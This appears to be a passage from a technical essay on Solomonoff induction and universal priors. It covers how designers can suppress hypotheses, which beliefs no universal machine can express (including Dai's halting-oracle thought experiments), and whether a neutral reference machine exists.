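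The method works if a program can list the allowed hypotheses by printing a series of programs, each of which approximates one hypothesis from below. We give the first hypothesis a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. We can then approximate ρ from below, as the mixing lemma requires, by running all the approximations in parallel. For example, a designer could allow only coins whose chance of landing on 0 is a fraction between 40% and 60%, because a program can list all such fractions.

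The suppression has an effect only if the allowed hypotheses also predict badly where the forbidden ones predict well. If the designer allows everything except "all zeros", the list includes M. Then ρ contains a multiple of M, which contains a multiple of "all zeros", and this share is not reduced by the factor of 2^(−100). The coin example avoids this problem because every allowed coin gives a run of n zeros a probability of at most 0.6ⁿ.

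### Which classes can a program list?

We can't make the list by testing every machine and keeping those with the right property. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that no algorithm can test every program for a property that depends only on the program's output, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice considered programs that list whole numbers, but the same reasoning applies to machines that print bits.

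We can prove this from Turing's result that no program can decide, for every computation, whether it finishes. Suppose we had a test for some property that a machine T has and a machine that prints nothing lacks. For any computation, we can build a machine that first runs the computation without printing anything and, if it finishes, behaves like T. This machine has the property exactly when the computation finishes, so the test would tell us whether it finishes, contradicting Turing's result. If the machine that prints nothing has the property, we use a T that lacks it instead.

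Our recipe doesn't always need such a test, though. Rice distinguishes a list of every program for each member of a class from a list of at least one program for each member. The second kind is enough for ρ. For example, we can easily write one coin-flipping program for each fraction between 40% and 60%, even though no program can identify all the machines that behave like a fair coin, since some of them do so only after a long computation that may never finish.

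A program can also list all the universal priors, even though no program can list all the universal machines. For every hypothesis ν and every positive integer k, it lists the mixture that gives weight 2^(−k) to M and the remaining weight to ν. Every such mixture is universal by the mixing lemma, and every universal prior has this form by the lemma's converse.

A designer can also forbid any recognizable pattern in the output, such as three ones in a row. Rice proved that no program can list all the programs in a class if the class includes some finite set but leaves out a larger set that contains it. For machines that print bits, the class "never prints three ones in a row" has the same difficulty, since a machine that has printed 11 might print another 1 at any time. But we can attach a monitor to every machine that stops the output just before a third 1 in a row. Machines that would never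 print the pattern are unaffected, and the others now obey the rule. The list of monitored machines therefore covers every allowed hypothesis and no forbidden ones. (A monitor that sees only the output cannot detect why a program makes its predictions, so it would not identify a hypothesis in which somebody chooses the predictions to mislead the forecaster.)

For some classes, even a list with one program per hypothesis is impossible. Sterkenburg points out that no program can list the computable hypotheses that leave no chance of stopping, although there are only countably many. If one could, we could compute a weighted sum of the whole list. Putnam's recipe would then give a computable sequence that this sum predicts badly, even though the list includes a hypothesis that predicts the sequence perfectly. Hutter (2003) studies such questions more generally in *On the Existence and Convergence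 of Computable Universal Priors*, defining seven classes of priors and asking, for each of the 49 pairings, whether one class contains a prior that dominates everything in the other.

In these cases a designer can settle for a smaller list. One option is to set a deadline, such as n² steps for the n-th bit, and have the machine switch to coin flips if a program misses it. Another is to include only machines that can be proved to have the property from a fixed set of axioms. Young mentions this option for universal machines and notes that it never includes the entire class. Either way, the list leaves out some hypotheses that the designer meant to allow. They remain in M, so using them takes at most 100 more bits.

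### Reviving a suppressed hypothesis

Suppose that a forbidden hypothesis ν has a weight of w on U. After data x, its odds against ρ on V are about

2^(−100) × w × ν(x)/ρ(x).

To bring ν level with ρ, the data must favor ν by log₂(1/w) + 100 bits, which is 100 bits more than without the suppression.

With the coins, "all zeros" needs 112 bits, because its codeword on U has twelve. Each zero provides at least 0.737 bits, since the best allowed coin gives it a probability of 60%. So the odds are at least even after 152 zeros, and at least 1,000 to 1 in favor of "all zeros" after 166. The same calculation works for other strengths of suppression:

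| Weight of M in the mixture | Zeros needed for even odds, at most | Total loss on endless zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 30 | At most 22 bits |
| 2^(−100) | 152 | At most 112 bits |
| 2^(−1000) | 1,374 | At most 1,012 bits |
| 0 (certainty) | Never | Unlimited |

In the last row, the forecaster uses ρ alone, never gives the next zero a probability above 60%, and has lost at least 737,000 bits after a million zeros. When M has a weight of 2^(−1000), the starting odds against "all zeros" are far greater than anyone could justify from experience, but fewer than 1,400 observations are enough to overturn them.

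Other hypotheses may take much more or much less data to revive. If the prior is nearly certain that bit 1000 is 1, a single 0 there is enough. As with the favored predictor that expected alternating bits, ρ's weight falls to zero, and the forecaster's total regret relative to an M user is 100 bits. Someone who had conditioned on bit 1000 being 1 could make no forecast after seeing the 0, because their prior gives the data probability zero.

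At the other extreme, suppose the data come from a coin that lands on 0 61% of the time, just outside the allowed range. Each flip then favors the 61% coin over the 60% coin by only about 0.0003 bits on average. If the 61% coin also has a twelve-bit codeword on U, it takes about 370,000 flips to reach even odds. The delay does little harm, since the forecaster can forecast 60% in the meantime and be off by only one percentage point.

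A forbidden hypothesis can also behave exactly like an allowed coin for a trillion bits and then print only zeros. Before the switch to zeros, no data can change its odds relative to that coin, just as no evidence could weaken the punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior while the agent obeyed. After the switch, each zero again favors the hypothesis by at least 0.737 bits. A user of V recovers within a few hundred bits if the hypothesis has a reasonably short codeword, but a user of ρ alone never recovers.

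If the truth is on the allowed list, keeping M in the mixture with weight 2^(−100) makes the V user lose at most about 10^(−30) bits relative to someone who uses ρ alone.

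## Which beliefs can no universal machine express?

No universal machine can express certainty that a computable hypothesis is false. Other beliefs cannot be expressed because of limits on what programs can compute, or because of the form every universal prior must take. A machine can often approximate such a belief, so we also need to know what effect the remaining difference has.

### Computable priors

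If k of the first n bits are ones, Laplace's rule forecasts that the next bit will be 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). A program can compute this, so we can apply Putnam's recipe, which always picks the bit with the lower forecast probability, or 0 if there is a tie.

Laplace's rule starts at 50–50, so the first bit is 0. The rule then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 1. The counts are now level, so the third bit is 0. Continuing this way produces the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Laplace's rule loses about 103 bits on the first hundred, slightly more than treating every bit as a coin flip, and it keeps losing at least one bit per step forever.

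A universal prior's total loss on any computable sequence has a finite bound. For every computable prior, Putnam's recipe produces a computable sequence on which that prior's total loss grows without bound. So no computable prior, including the fair coin and Laplace's rule, is universal.

Hutter extends the result to priors that a program can approximate to any desired precision but not compute exactly, such as a coin whose chance of landing on 1 is an irrational number. We compute each forecast to within 0.1 and pick the bit that looks less likely. Its true probability is at most 0.6, so the first n bits have probability at most 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

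Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam asked for a computable method that eventually detects every computable pattern, and showed that no such method exists. Universal priors meet the detection requirement but are not computable.

If the favored predictor on the seven-bit machine is Laplace's rule, the mismatch gives the user a regret of at most 0.011 bits relative to that rule. If the data do alternate, and "alternating bits" has a twelve-bit codeword on U, the machine's user gives that pattern even odds after eighteen bits, while the Laplace forecaster never learns it.

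### Data that never stop

Wood and colleagues give a lower limit on how likely a universal machine's output is to stop. After any string x of n bits, the probability that nothing follows is at least

c × 2^(−K(n)),

where c is positive and depends only on the machine. To prove this, consider a machine that reads a number n, runs U until it has printed n bits, and then stops. Suppose U has a q-bit codeword for this machine. If we put that codeword and the shortest description of n in front of any program for x, we get a program that prints x and nothing more. These programs make up a share of at least 2^(−q−K(n)) of the probability of x.

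For example, if q is 20 and n is a million, the description of n takes at most 31 bits, so the chance that the data end exactly there is at least 2^(−51), or about 4 × 10^(−16). A designer can make the chance of stopping very small by giving nearly all the weight to a hypothesis that never stops, but cannot make it zero.

Wood and colleagues use this limit to construct a prior that dominates every hypothesis although no universal machine produces it. They start with any universal prior, halve the probability of every string of two or more bits, and set the probabilities of the strings 0 and 1 to exactly 1/2 each. The new prior makes a first bit certain, whereas every universal machine has some chance of printing nothing. A program can still approximate the new prior from below, and anyone using it loses at most one bit more than with the original, so they can learn everything that a universal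 machine's user can. This particular limit comes from the definition of a universal machine.

We can guarantee the first n bits in the same way, adding up to n bits of regret, but we cannot guarantee every bit. If a prior gives stopping zero probability, the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to exactly 1. As Hutter notes, lower estimates for every string of that length except x then give an upper estimate for x. So a program that can approximate such a prior from below can also compute it to any precision, and Putnam's argument applies.

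This excludes the prior of a forecaster who is certain that the data come from some computable source that never stops, and who gives every such source a positive weight. No machine, universal or not, has this prior. Sterkenburg considers the forecaster's assumption seemingly more natural than the one behind universal priors.

Normalizing a universal prior removes the probability it gives to the sequence stopping. Because M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x), this can only raise the forecast probabilities of the next bit, so the user's loss never increases. But no program can approximate the normalized prior from below, which is also true after conditioning on data.

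Some authors keep the missing probability and interpret it as the chance that the world ends, but Sterkenburg objects that a forecaster who takes this possibility seriously could encode it in the data.

### Disregard for simplicity

For any finite set of hypotheses, a designer can choose a machine whose user disregards how complicated each one is. By the mixing lemma, the designer can give a million hypotheses equal weights, or give the most complicated one the largest weight. The coding theorem, which goes back to Levin, shows why no machine can do this for all hypotheses at once.

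We number the hypotheses by listing programs that approximate them, and write K(i) for the length of the shortest program for the number i on a fixed machine U. Let wᵢ be the weight of the i-th hypothesis in the prior of some other universal machine. Then there is a constant C such that, for every i,

wᵢ ≤ C × 2^(−K(i)).

The proof turns weights into codewords. A program approximates the weights from below. Each time its estimate of wᵢ passes a new power of two, 2^(−k), we request a codeword of k + 1 bits for i. The codewords for i take up less than wᵢ of the available code space, so we can assign them all by the Kraft–Chaitin lemma. The shortest one has at most log₂(1/wᵢ) + 2 bits. If emulating the decoding machine on U takes d bits, K(i) is at most log₂(1/wᵢ) + 2 + d, so we can take C = 2^(d+2).

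We can also write any universal prior with weights that are at least some positive constant times 2^(−K(i)), by the rearrangement that Sterkenburg used against Hutter's optimality argument. The coding theorem also bounds these weights from above, so every universal prior has a list of weights that matches 2^(−K(i)) up to constant factors.

Suppose a designer picks an infinite sequence of hypotheses, the n-th with a complexity of at least 1,000n bits, and tries to give the n-th a weight of 2^(−n). The tenth hypothesis would have a complexity of at least 10,000 bits and a weight of about one in a thousand, so C would have to be at least 2^9,990. A machine can give the tenth hypothesis that weight, but describing the machine's weights to U takes almost ten thousand bits, because the description has to identify the hypothesis. No constant C is large enough for the whole sequence, and no program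 can approximate the weights from below.

A designer also cannot strengthen the preference for simplicity indefinitely. Suppose we give the i-th hypothesis a weight of 2^(−2K(i)), so a hypothesis with a complexity of 1,000 bits gets 2^(−2,000). The list of hypotheses also includes U's own prior. If that prior has a complexity of 30 bits, it gets a weight of 2^(−60), and it contains the 1,000-bit hypothesis with a weight of roughly 2^(−1,000). The 1,000-bit hypothesis therefore has an effective weight of about 2^(−1,060).

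These results concern the trend over infinitely many hypotheses and do not determine which of two particular theories has more weight. If C is 2^1,000, a theory can overcome a disadvantage of hundreds of bits.

### The aliens' black box

A program can approximate every hypothesis in a universal mixture, but it might not be possible for any program to approximate the world. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines aliens who sell black boxes that they describe as halting oracles, devices that correctly determine whether any given program will finish. Earth's scientists test a sample in every way they can and find no errors. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses a universal prior, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and attributes the correct answers to chance. Dai concludes that universal priors do not fully capture our intuitive notion of induction.

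*A Potential Problem with Using Solomonoff Induction as a Prior* (2011) gives a version of the example without aliens. Physicists measure a constant of nature and notice that its n-th binary digit seems to be 1 exactly when the n-th program halts. A universal prior gives no weight to the hypothesis that this holds for every digit.

But the AI in Dai's story would forecast much better than Dai suggests. Suppose the scientists ask about the first million programs on a standard list and write down 1 for each program that finishes and 0 for each that does not. A machine can reproduce this record after reading two numbers, one million and the number of these programs that finish. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have finished, then prints the record. The two numbers take 31 and 20 bits. If U has a 50-bit codeword for the machine, M gives the record a probability of at least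 2^(−101), whereas coin flips would produce it with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

The AI therefore loses at most 101 bits on a million answers, and gives the correct answer a probability below 1/2 fewer than 101 times. For two million questions, the limit rises to 103 bits. No fixed limit holds for every number of questions, because the infinite list of answers is uncomputable and M's probability for its first n bits shrinks to zero as n grows. A person who trusted the aliens from the start would lose nothing. The AI cannot express that trust, but it can imitate it and lose only a few more bits each time the number of questions doubles.

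A comment under *Polarized Gamma Rays and Manifest Infinity* replaces the box with a sheet of paper. The aliens claim it shows the first thousand bits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips will finish. Over generations, people verify a few of the bits. The comment argues that a universal prior would still give the next bit only a 50% chance of being correct, because no short program can generate omega.

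That is roughly right for a forecaster who has not yet read the sheet. But once the sheet is part of the data, a short program can predict that each verified bit will match the corresponding bit on the sheet. If the codeword for this hypothesis is 20 bits longer than the one for "the verified bits are coin flips", 20 matches make the odds even, and 10 more make them about 1,000 to 1 in favor of matching.

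### Forecasts and bets

Dai returned to the problem four years later in the discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the purpose of a universal prior is to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, which does not require assuming that the universe is computable. If a person's reasoning about oracles is computable, the mixture includes the resulting forecasts as one of its hypotheses.

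The regret bound supports this reply, because it holds for every string, regardless of what produced it. Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat a universal prior at prediction, but asked what would happen if people could add uncomputable devices to their minds. The bound does not limit how much better than the universal prior such a person could predict.

Dai also argues that good forecasts need not lead to good decisions. In Dai's example, an opponent with unlimited computing power always chooses the bit to which M gives the lower probability. A player who guesses whichever bit M favors is wrong every time. A player who always guesses 0 is right whenever M favors 1, which Dai argues must happen infinitely often, so this player's lead grows without limit.

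Yudkowsky answered that the forecasts themselves would be almost as good as those of a fair coin. If the coin has a six-bit codeword, M loses at most six bits more than the coin over the whole sequence. Each time M gives the correct bit a probability of 0.4 or less, it loses at least 0.32 bits more than the coin, so this can happen at most eighteen times. M's forecasts approach 50% but stay slightly on the wrong side of it, and a guess depends only on which side they are on.

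Yudkowsky asked for an example without a malicious opponent, and Dai offered one based on Busy Beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number that a program of size n can print before it finishes. It grows faster than any computable function. The data are runs of ones with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, separated by single zeros. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0, and a bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100).

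A person who knows this should bet on 1 after the first few runs, because the later runs are so long that the tiny payments add up to far more than 1. An agent that uses M bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100). Dai argues informally that this keeps happening at places with short descriptions, such as when a run reaches twice the length of the previous one. The agent gives up 2^(−100) each time, and these losses grow without limit.

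Dai argues that someone can prove that one bet is better than another without being able to compute the expected value of either. The person in this game reasons this way and has not calculated a better forecast. The regret bound compares numerical forecasts, so it does not cover this kind of reasoning. Abram Demski, another participant, suggested describing such beliefs as incompletely specified probabilities.

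These examples show that M is not the best prior for every bet, but not that some other prior would be. According to a comment under *A Potential Problem with Using Solomonoff Induction as a Prior*, a lucky enough human can beat any prior, computable or not.

### Machines with oracles

We could try to accommodate the aliens' box by changing the type of computer, so that every monotone machine can consult a halting oracle while it runs. We can list these machines, build a universal one, and feed it coin flips as before. In the resulting prior, the hypothesis that the box's answers are all correct has a codeword and a positive weight.

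But Turing's argument also applies to machines with an oracle, so none of them can decide, for every machine of the same kind, whether it will finish. If the aliens return with a box that can do this, the new prior gives it zero probability. Dai made this objection in 2005, and Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's argument also applies at every level of this hierarchy.

A program can compute estimates that converge to M's forecasts, but it can't tell when they are close. A halting oracle solves this problem. We write a program that searches for a later estimate differing from the current one by more than, say, 0.01, and use the oracle to determine whether the program will halt. If it won't, the current estimate is within 0.01 of M's forecast. With the oracle we can therefore compute M's forecasts to any precision and apply Putnam's recipe to them. The resulting sequence is essentially the one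 that Dai's malicious opponent produces.

| Prior | What it takes to compute its forecasts | Where to find a sequence on which its loss has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin or Laplace's rule | An ordinary program | Among computable sequences |
| M | A program with a halting oracle | Among sequences computable with that oracle |
| Universal prior for machines with a halting oracle | A program with a halting oracle for those machines | Among sequences computable with the stronger oracle |

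On the sequence in the second row, a user of M loses about one bit at every step, while a user of the third prior loses only a bounded total. M's loss here is much worse than the few bits it loses for each doubling of the aliens' answers. Hutter uses the same connection between oracles and convergent estimates to prove that no prior with convergent estimates dominates all the never-stopping sources that also have convergent estimates. A normalized universal prior is therefore not universal for its own level.

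Dai had also proposed leaving computers out of the definition and weighting objects by the length of their descriptions in formal set theory. Halting oracles of every level in the table have finite descriptions in that language. But by Tarski's undefinability theorem, such a language cannot define truth for its own statements. A device that could decide every statement of set theory would therefore have no finite description in it and would get zero weight. Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* makes the same argument about priors based on second-order logic.

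Dai's argument from Berry's paradox applies to any definable prior P over a list of objects. We can define a second prior that, for each n, gives probability 1/3ⁿ to the first object whose probability under P is below some far smaller threshold. If the thresholds shrink fast enough, P does not dominate the second prior, even though the second takes only a few words to define once we have P.

One reply in the discussion of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* is that a description no program can use should not count toward simplicity. Dai answers that we cannot be sure physics forbids a device that finds objects described this way. The disagreement is about whether a prior should allow for such a device, and a prior that allows for one device will still exclude a stronger one.

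Mixing the priors from many levels does not end the hierarchy. At most k hypotheses can have a weight of 1/k or more, so we can number all the hypotheses with positive weight. We can combine any numbered list of oracles into a single oracle, and a halting oracle for the machines that use it is stronger than every oracle on the list.

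## Is there a neutral reference machine?

Anyone who uses a universal prior has to choose a reference machine, and the choice can encode almost any starting belief. A machine would be neutral if people with different expectations could all accept it as a fair starting point. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine exists and whether anyone needs one.

Even a neutral reference machine must favor some hypotheses over others, because a forecaster with no preferences cannot generalize from what it has seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland, illustrates this with an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose we have seen that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19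 possible values at 0, so a forecaster who starts with equal confidence in every function learns nothing about the value at 0. Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged, but the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 fits the observations just as well, and its value at 0 is 9.

We can't get the missing preference from experience with earlier problems either. A series of problems can be treated as one large problem, so the same counting argument applies. If every possible series is equally probable, we learn nothing about the next problem from solving the first hundred. We therefore need some preference before we see any problems, and a neutral machine would have to provide one that we could justify as the default.

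### The search for a natural machine

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, called identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem about universal induction, and probably the hardest. A solution would answer one of the two main criticisms of algorithmic information theory. The modest version is to list desirable properties and show that some machine has them all, and the ambitious version is to find a single best machine. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) still listed the problem as open.

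People readily agree about bad examples, which is one reason to expect an answer. Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* compares an ordinary, simple machine, U_nice, with a machine called U_bad. If its input is 0, U_bad prints s, a particular string of a million coin flips. If its input begins with 1, it runs U_nice on the rest. The probability of s is more than 1/2 on U_bad but only about 2^(−1,000,000) on U_nice. U_bad looks rigged, as do Leike and Hutter's bad machines, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it without already favoring U_nice.

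Choosing the universal machine with the smallest table of instructions still depends on a choice of notation. Standard Turing machines have instructions for writing one symbol and moving one square. If the basic instructions were different, different machines would have small tables. Counting logic gates or the characters in a program instead could change the ranking again.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers a more careful test, which fixes a reference machine and accepts another machine only if each can emulate the other with a short program. If U_nice is the reference, U_bad fails, because U_nice needs about a million bits to emulate it. If U_bad is the reference, U_nice fails for the same reason. So the result depends on which reference machine we choose. Machines that pass can also have very different priors. If two machines can emulate each other with 20-bit programs,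 their odds between two hypotheses can still differ by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

### Machines that emulate each other at random

However, U_bad can emulate U_nice with a single bit, while U_nice needs about a million bits to emulate U_bad. Müller tried to use this asymmetry to define naturalness without a reference machine.

In Müller's setting, a machine that has read one bit of input treats the remaining bits as some machine, possibly a different one, would treat a whole input. For example, U_bad becomes U_nice after reading a 1. Feeding coin flips to any universal machine therefore produces a random walk from machine to machine. If only one of the two possible next machines is universal, the walk moves to that one.

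Suppose that in the long run the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started. We could then average the machines' priors, using these shares as weights. If a program could approximate the weights from below, the average would be a universal mixture. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, it would then also be the prior of a single universal machine.

A toy calculation shows why this looked promising. If U_nice and U_bad were the only universal machines, the walk would leave U_bad after one step but would have only about a 2^(−1,000,000) chance of leaving U_nice at each step. It would therefore spend about 2^1,000,000 times as long at U_nice.

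But Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. The proof constructs an infinite chain of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Each machine Mᵢ first reads i bits. If the bits are all zeros, Mᵢ then acts as an ordinary universal machine U. Otherwise, it acts as the next machine in the chain. Every machine in the chain is universal because it can act as U.

The walk leaves the chain with probability 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂, 1/8 at M₃, and so on. The probability that it never leaves is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%. The machines in the chain are all different, so a walk that stays on the chain never returns to M₁. Since the walk can reach M₁ from every universal machine, it eventually stops returning to any given machine, and the long-run fraction of steps spent at each machine is zero.

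Fixed shares do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, we choose a reset word and a universal machine U, and rebuild every machine so that it turns into U whenever the word appears in its input. If the reset word has two bits, the rebuilt version of U gets a share of at least 1/4, but we could have chosen a different U.

Even when the shares exist, a rigged machine's share may be larger than the toy calculation suggests. Müller proves that if one machine can emulate a second with k bits, the first machine's share is at most 2ᵏ times the second's. For a set that contains both U_bad and U_nice, this guarantees only that U_bad's share is at most twice U_nice's.

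### Renaming the outputs

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Suppose we rename the outputs of every machine by a computable rule, such as one that swaps s with a string of a million zeros and leaves all other strings alone. If one machine could emulate another with some codeword, its renamed version can emulate the other's renamed version with the same codeword. So we cannot use the emulation relations to distinguish U_nice from its renamed version, on which s has a short program and the million zeros do not.

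If the random walk had long-run shares, a machine and any renamed version of it would have the same share. There are infinitely many renamings, so infinitely many machines would have the same positive share, and the total would exceed 1.

For forecasting, a renaming has to work one bit at a time. For example, inverting every bit from the eleventh on swaps "all zeros" with "ten zeros, then ones", and this swap is the difference between the two toy languages. Goodman's "grue" comes from the same kind of renaming.

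Müller argues, but does not prove, that every attempt to eliminate machine dependence will face this ambiguity. The argument is strong against methods that use only facts about how machines emulate each other, since renaming preserves those facts. We could resolve the ambiguity by considering what the strings stand for. If the bits come from a thermometer, we might prefer a language in which an instrument that works the same way every day has a short description. But we would then be using knowledge of the world to choose the machine.

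### Starting from what we know

Solomonoff came to accept this, and recommended using the machine to encode prior knowledge. Two people with different machines are then like two Bayesians with different experience, and neither needs a neutral machine. But a machine can also encode "knowledge" that nobody has. For example, someone can adopt U_bad without any reason to expect s.

In 2011, Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter proposed conditioning on all our background knowledge, after which the starting machine should matter little. This works well in one respect. Suppose this knowledge is a digital library of 10¹⁵ bits that includes interpreters for every programming language in use, all written for one simple processor. A reference machine can run a program that predicts the library as well as the machine's own prior does, then finds one of the interpreters and uses it to run a theory written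 in that language.

Besides the theory itself, this requires a fixed set of instructions, the length of the library, and the interpreter's position. The length and the position take at most 63 bits each in the simple self-delimiting code. So any theory with a short Python program has a fairly short description on every machine where the fixed instructions are short. If they are short on U_nice, they are also short on U_bad, which needs only one more bit.

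But conditioning doesn't make a strange theory less probable if that theory also predicts the library. The machines U and V described earlier can emulate each other with 100 bits, and the odds between hypotheses A and B are 1 to 1 on U and 2²⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of A on V. If both hypotheses predict the whole library with certainty, reading it leaves both users' odds unchanged, however long the library is.

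If B turns out to be right about the new data, the V user can do even worse than the original regret bound might suggest:

| | Loss on the library | Loss on the new data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U user | 100 bits | 1 bit | 101 bits |
| V user | 1 bit | 200 bits | 201 bits |

The V user's total regret is 100 bits, as the bound requires. But the V user was 99 bits ahead after the library, so the regret on the new data alone is 199 bits. When a single computable source generates both the library and the new data, long experience makes the two users' forecasts agree with high probability. But the proposal fails for theories that make the same predictions about everything we know so far and different predictions about what comes next, which are the cases where people most need the prior.

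How the knowledge enters also matters. Ebtekar and colleagues compare conditioning on past data with putting those data on a separate tape that programs can consult. Suppose the past data are a long row of zeros. A forecaster who conditions on them expects more zeros, and gives a 1 less and less probability, approaching zero, as the row gets longer. If the zeros are on a separate tape instead, the forecaster treats the new data as a fresh start and always gives a 1 at least some fixed positive probability. The separate tape gives a regret bound for each new dataset, but the constant in that bound may add to the forecaster's regret every time. Conditioning gives a better bound on total regret across datasets.

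### Claims that hold for every machine

If no machine is special, we could restrict ourselves to conclusions that hold for all of them. *Realism about the external world* is a debate between the philosopher Kelvin McQueen and Müller, who defends a theory called Algorithmic Idealism. According to this theory, an observer is a pattern of data, and a normalized universal prior gives the objective chance of each possible next bit. An objective chance should not depend on an arbitrary machine, so the theory counts as its predictions only claims that hold for every universal machine. We must also keep the machine fixed as the data grow. (McQueen's objections concern other matters, such as what these chances are chances of.)

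Theorists of algorithmic information already follow a similar rule when they prove theorems. The claim that another 1 becomes nearly certain as a row of ones grows satisfies the rule, but individual forecasts, such as the one after ten zeros, do not. The paper accepts that the theory's claims mainly concern long strings and that no exact threshold defines "long". It compares this to approximations in physics that require some quantity to be small without specifying how small.

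Length alone does not make a forecast safe, as the theory's main application shows. Boltzmann brains are hypothetical brains with false memories that random fluctuations assemble for a moment. In some cosmological models, they vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so we might worry that we are about to dissolve into noise. Müller argues that we should still expect an ordinary next moment, because orderly data are easier to compress if they continue in an orderly way.

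Suppose your memories amount to n = 10¹⁵ bits. Let V be a version of the seven-bit machine whose favored predictor follows U for exactly n bits and then switches to coin flips. Both parts of V predict your memories equally well, so a V user now still has odds of 127 to 1 in favor of noise coming next. V can emulate U with seven bits, and U can emulate V with a codeword that contains 63 bits for n and some fixed instructions. So even after a very long string, some easily described machines do not predict an ordinary next moment.

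Müller's requirement to keep the machine fixed limits how long this mistake can last. If your experience stays orderly and U predicts each new bit with near certainty, the V user reaches even odds between order and noise after seven bits, and odds of about 1,000 to 1 against noise after seventeen. To produce the same mistake later, we would have to change n, which would break the requirement. For every machine, such mistakes become rare over a long run of experience, but this doesn't guarantee a good prediction about the next moment.

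### Access instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues ask which theories are accessible to a particular observer, instead of which are simple. To reproduce the text of *Hamlet*, for example, someone with no other resources needs the full text or a compressed copy. Someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues use "information vantage point" to mean all the information an observer has.

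To formalize this, they give the universal machine U a second input tape, called the oracle tape, which holds an infinite string q. For example, q might begin with a copy of the World Wide Web. The forecaster uses M^q(x), the probability that U's output begins with x when its program is a series of coin flips and q is on the oracle tape. A rival uses a predictor μₚ with code p, which can be infinitely long. For all data x,

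L(M^q, x) − L(μₚ, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant.

L is the total log loss, so the left side is the forecaster's regret. The constant depends only on U. The term MI^q(p : x) is the algorithmic mutual information between p and x given q, defined as

MI^q(p : x) = log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)],

where M^(p,q) is the prior with both p and q on the oracle tape. It measures how many bits of loss the forecaster would save on x by having p as well. The theorem therefore says that a rival can do much better than the forecaster only if the rival's code contains information about the data that the forecaster lacks.

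The proof has two steps. First, a forecaster who has both p and q can use a fixed program to run the rival's predictor, so their loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. Second, a forecaster who has only q loses exactly MI^q(p : x) bits more than the one who has both.

Ordinary regret bounds depend on the length of the rival's code, whether or not the code is relevant to the data. If that code contains a million bits of unrelated weather records, the ordinary bound can exceed a million bits. The new bound stays small because the records would barely reduce the forecaster's loss. If the data are a million coin flips and the rival's code contains them, the new bound is necessarily about a million bits.

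A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. If an r-bit program writes the rival's code using only q and random bits, the expected mutual information is at most r bits plus a constant. An engineer whose only information is q therefore can't expect a short procedure to produce a much better predictor. To apply this to real engineers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that all physical processes are computable.

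### When an oracle is more than a change of machine

If the oracle tape holds a finite amount of information followed only by zeros, we can build that information into another machine. Ebtekar and colleagues note that M^q is then an ordinary universal prior on that machine. The same is true of an endless string that a program can generate, such as the digits of π.

If q is uncomputable, M^q is not the prior of any ordinary universal machine. Suppose the program that copies the oracle tape to the output has a 20-bit codeword. Then M^q gives every beginning of q, however long, a probability of at least 2^(−20). Under an ordinary universal prior, the probability of a beginning of an uncomputable sequence shrinks to zero as the beginning gets longer. If q lists the answers to the halting problem, M^q can express the belief about the aliens' box that ordinary universal priors cannot.

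Real observers have only finite information, so in practice their oracles amount to changes of machine. The account adds a separation between a simple machine U that everyone shares and the information q that each observer brings. People who prefer different languages can put their own interpreters on the oracle tape. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the choice of U then matters little, as long as the few machines their proofs use have short codewords on U.

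However, the regret theorem does not exclude rigged machines. It still holds for a version of the seven-bit machine that gives U its oracle, with a constant seven bits larger, even though that machine's user starts out more than 99% confident in the favored predictor.

The arrangement of the oracle tape also affects the forecasts. In the simple code, the number 1,000 takes 19 bits and the number 10¹⁵ takes 63. Moving an interpreter from position 10¹⁵ to position 1,000 can make the theories that use it 2⁴⁴ times as probable, although the observer has learned nothing new. We can inspect how a program's storage is organized on a real computer, but it is much less clear what the corresponding facts would be for a person.

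Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no realistic alternative will predict the world much better than M^q, as measured by log loss, but they do not claim that M^q will predict it well.

### Choosing a machine as choosing a bias

Sterkenburg doubts that looking for the right machine is useful. Under the theory, all universal priors are equally good, so any reason to prefer one must come from outside the theory. Sterkenburg writes that such reasons "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". An inductive bias is any assumption that leads a learner to favor some predictions over others that fit the data equally well. Without a preferred machine, the advice to approximate universal induction means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks studying the bias of each learning method directly is more helpful.

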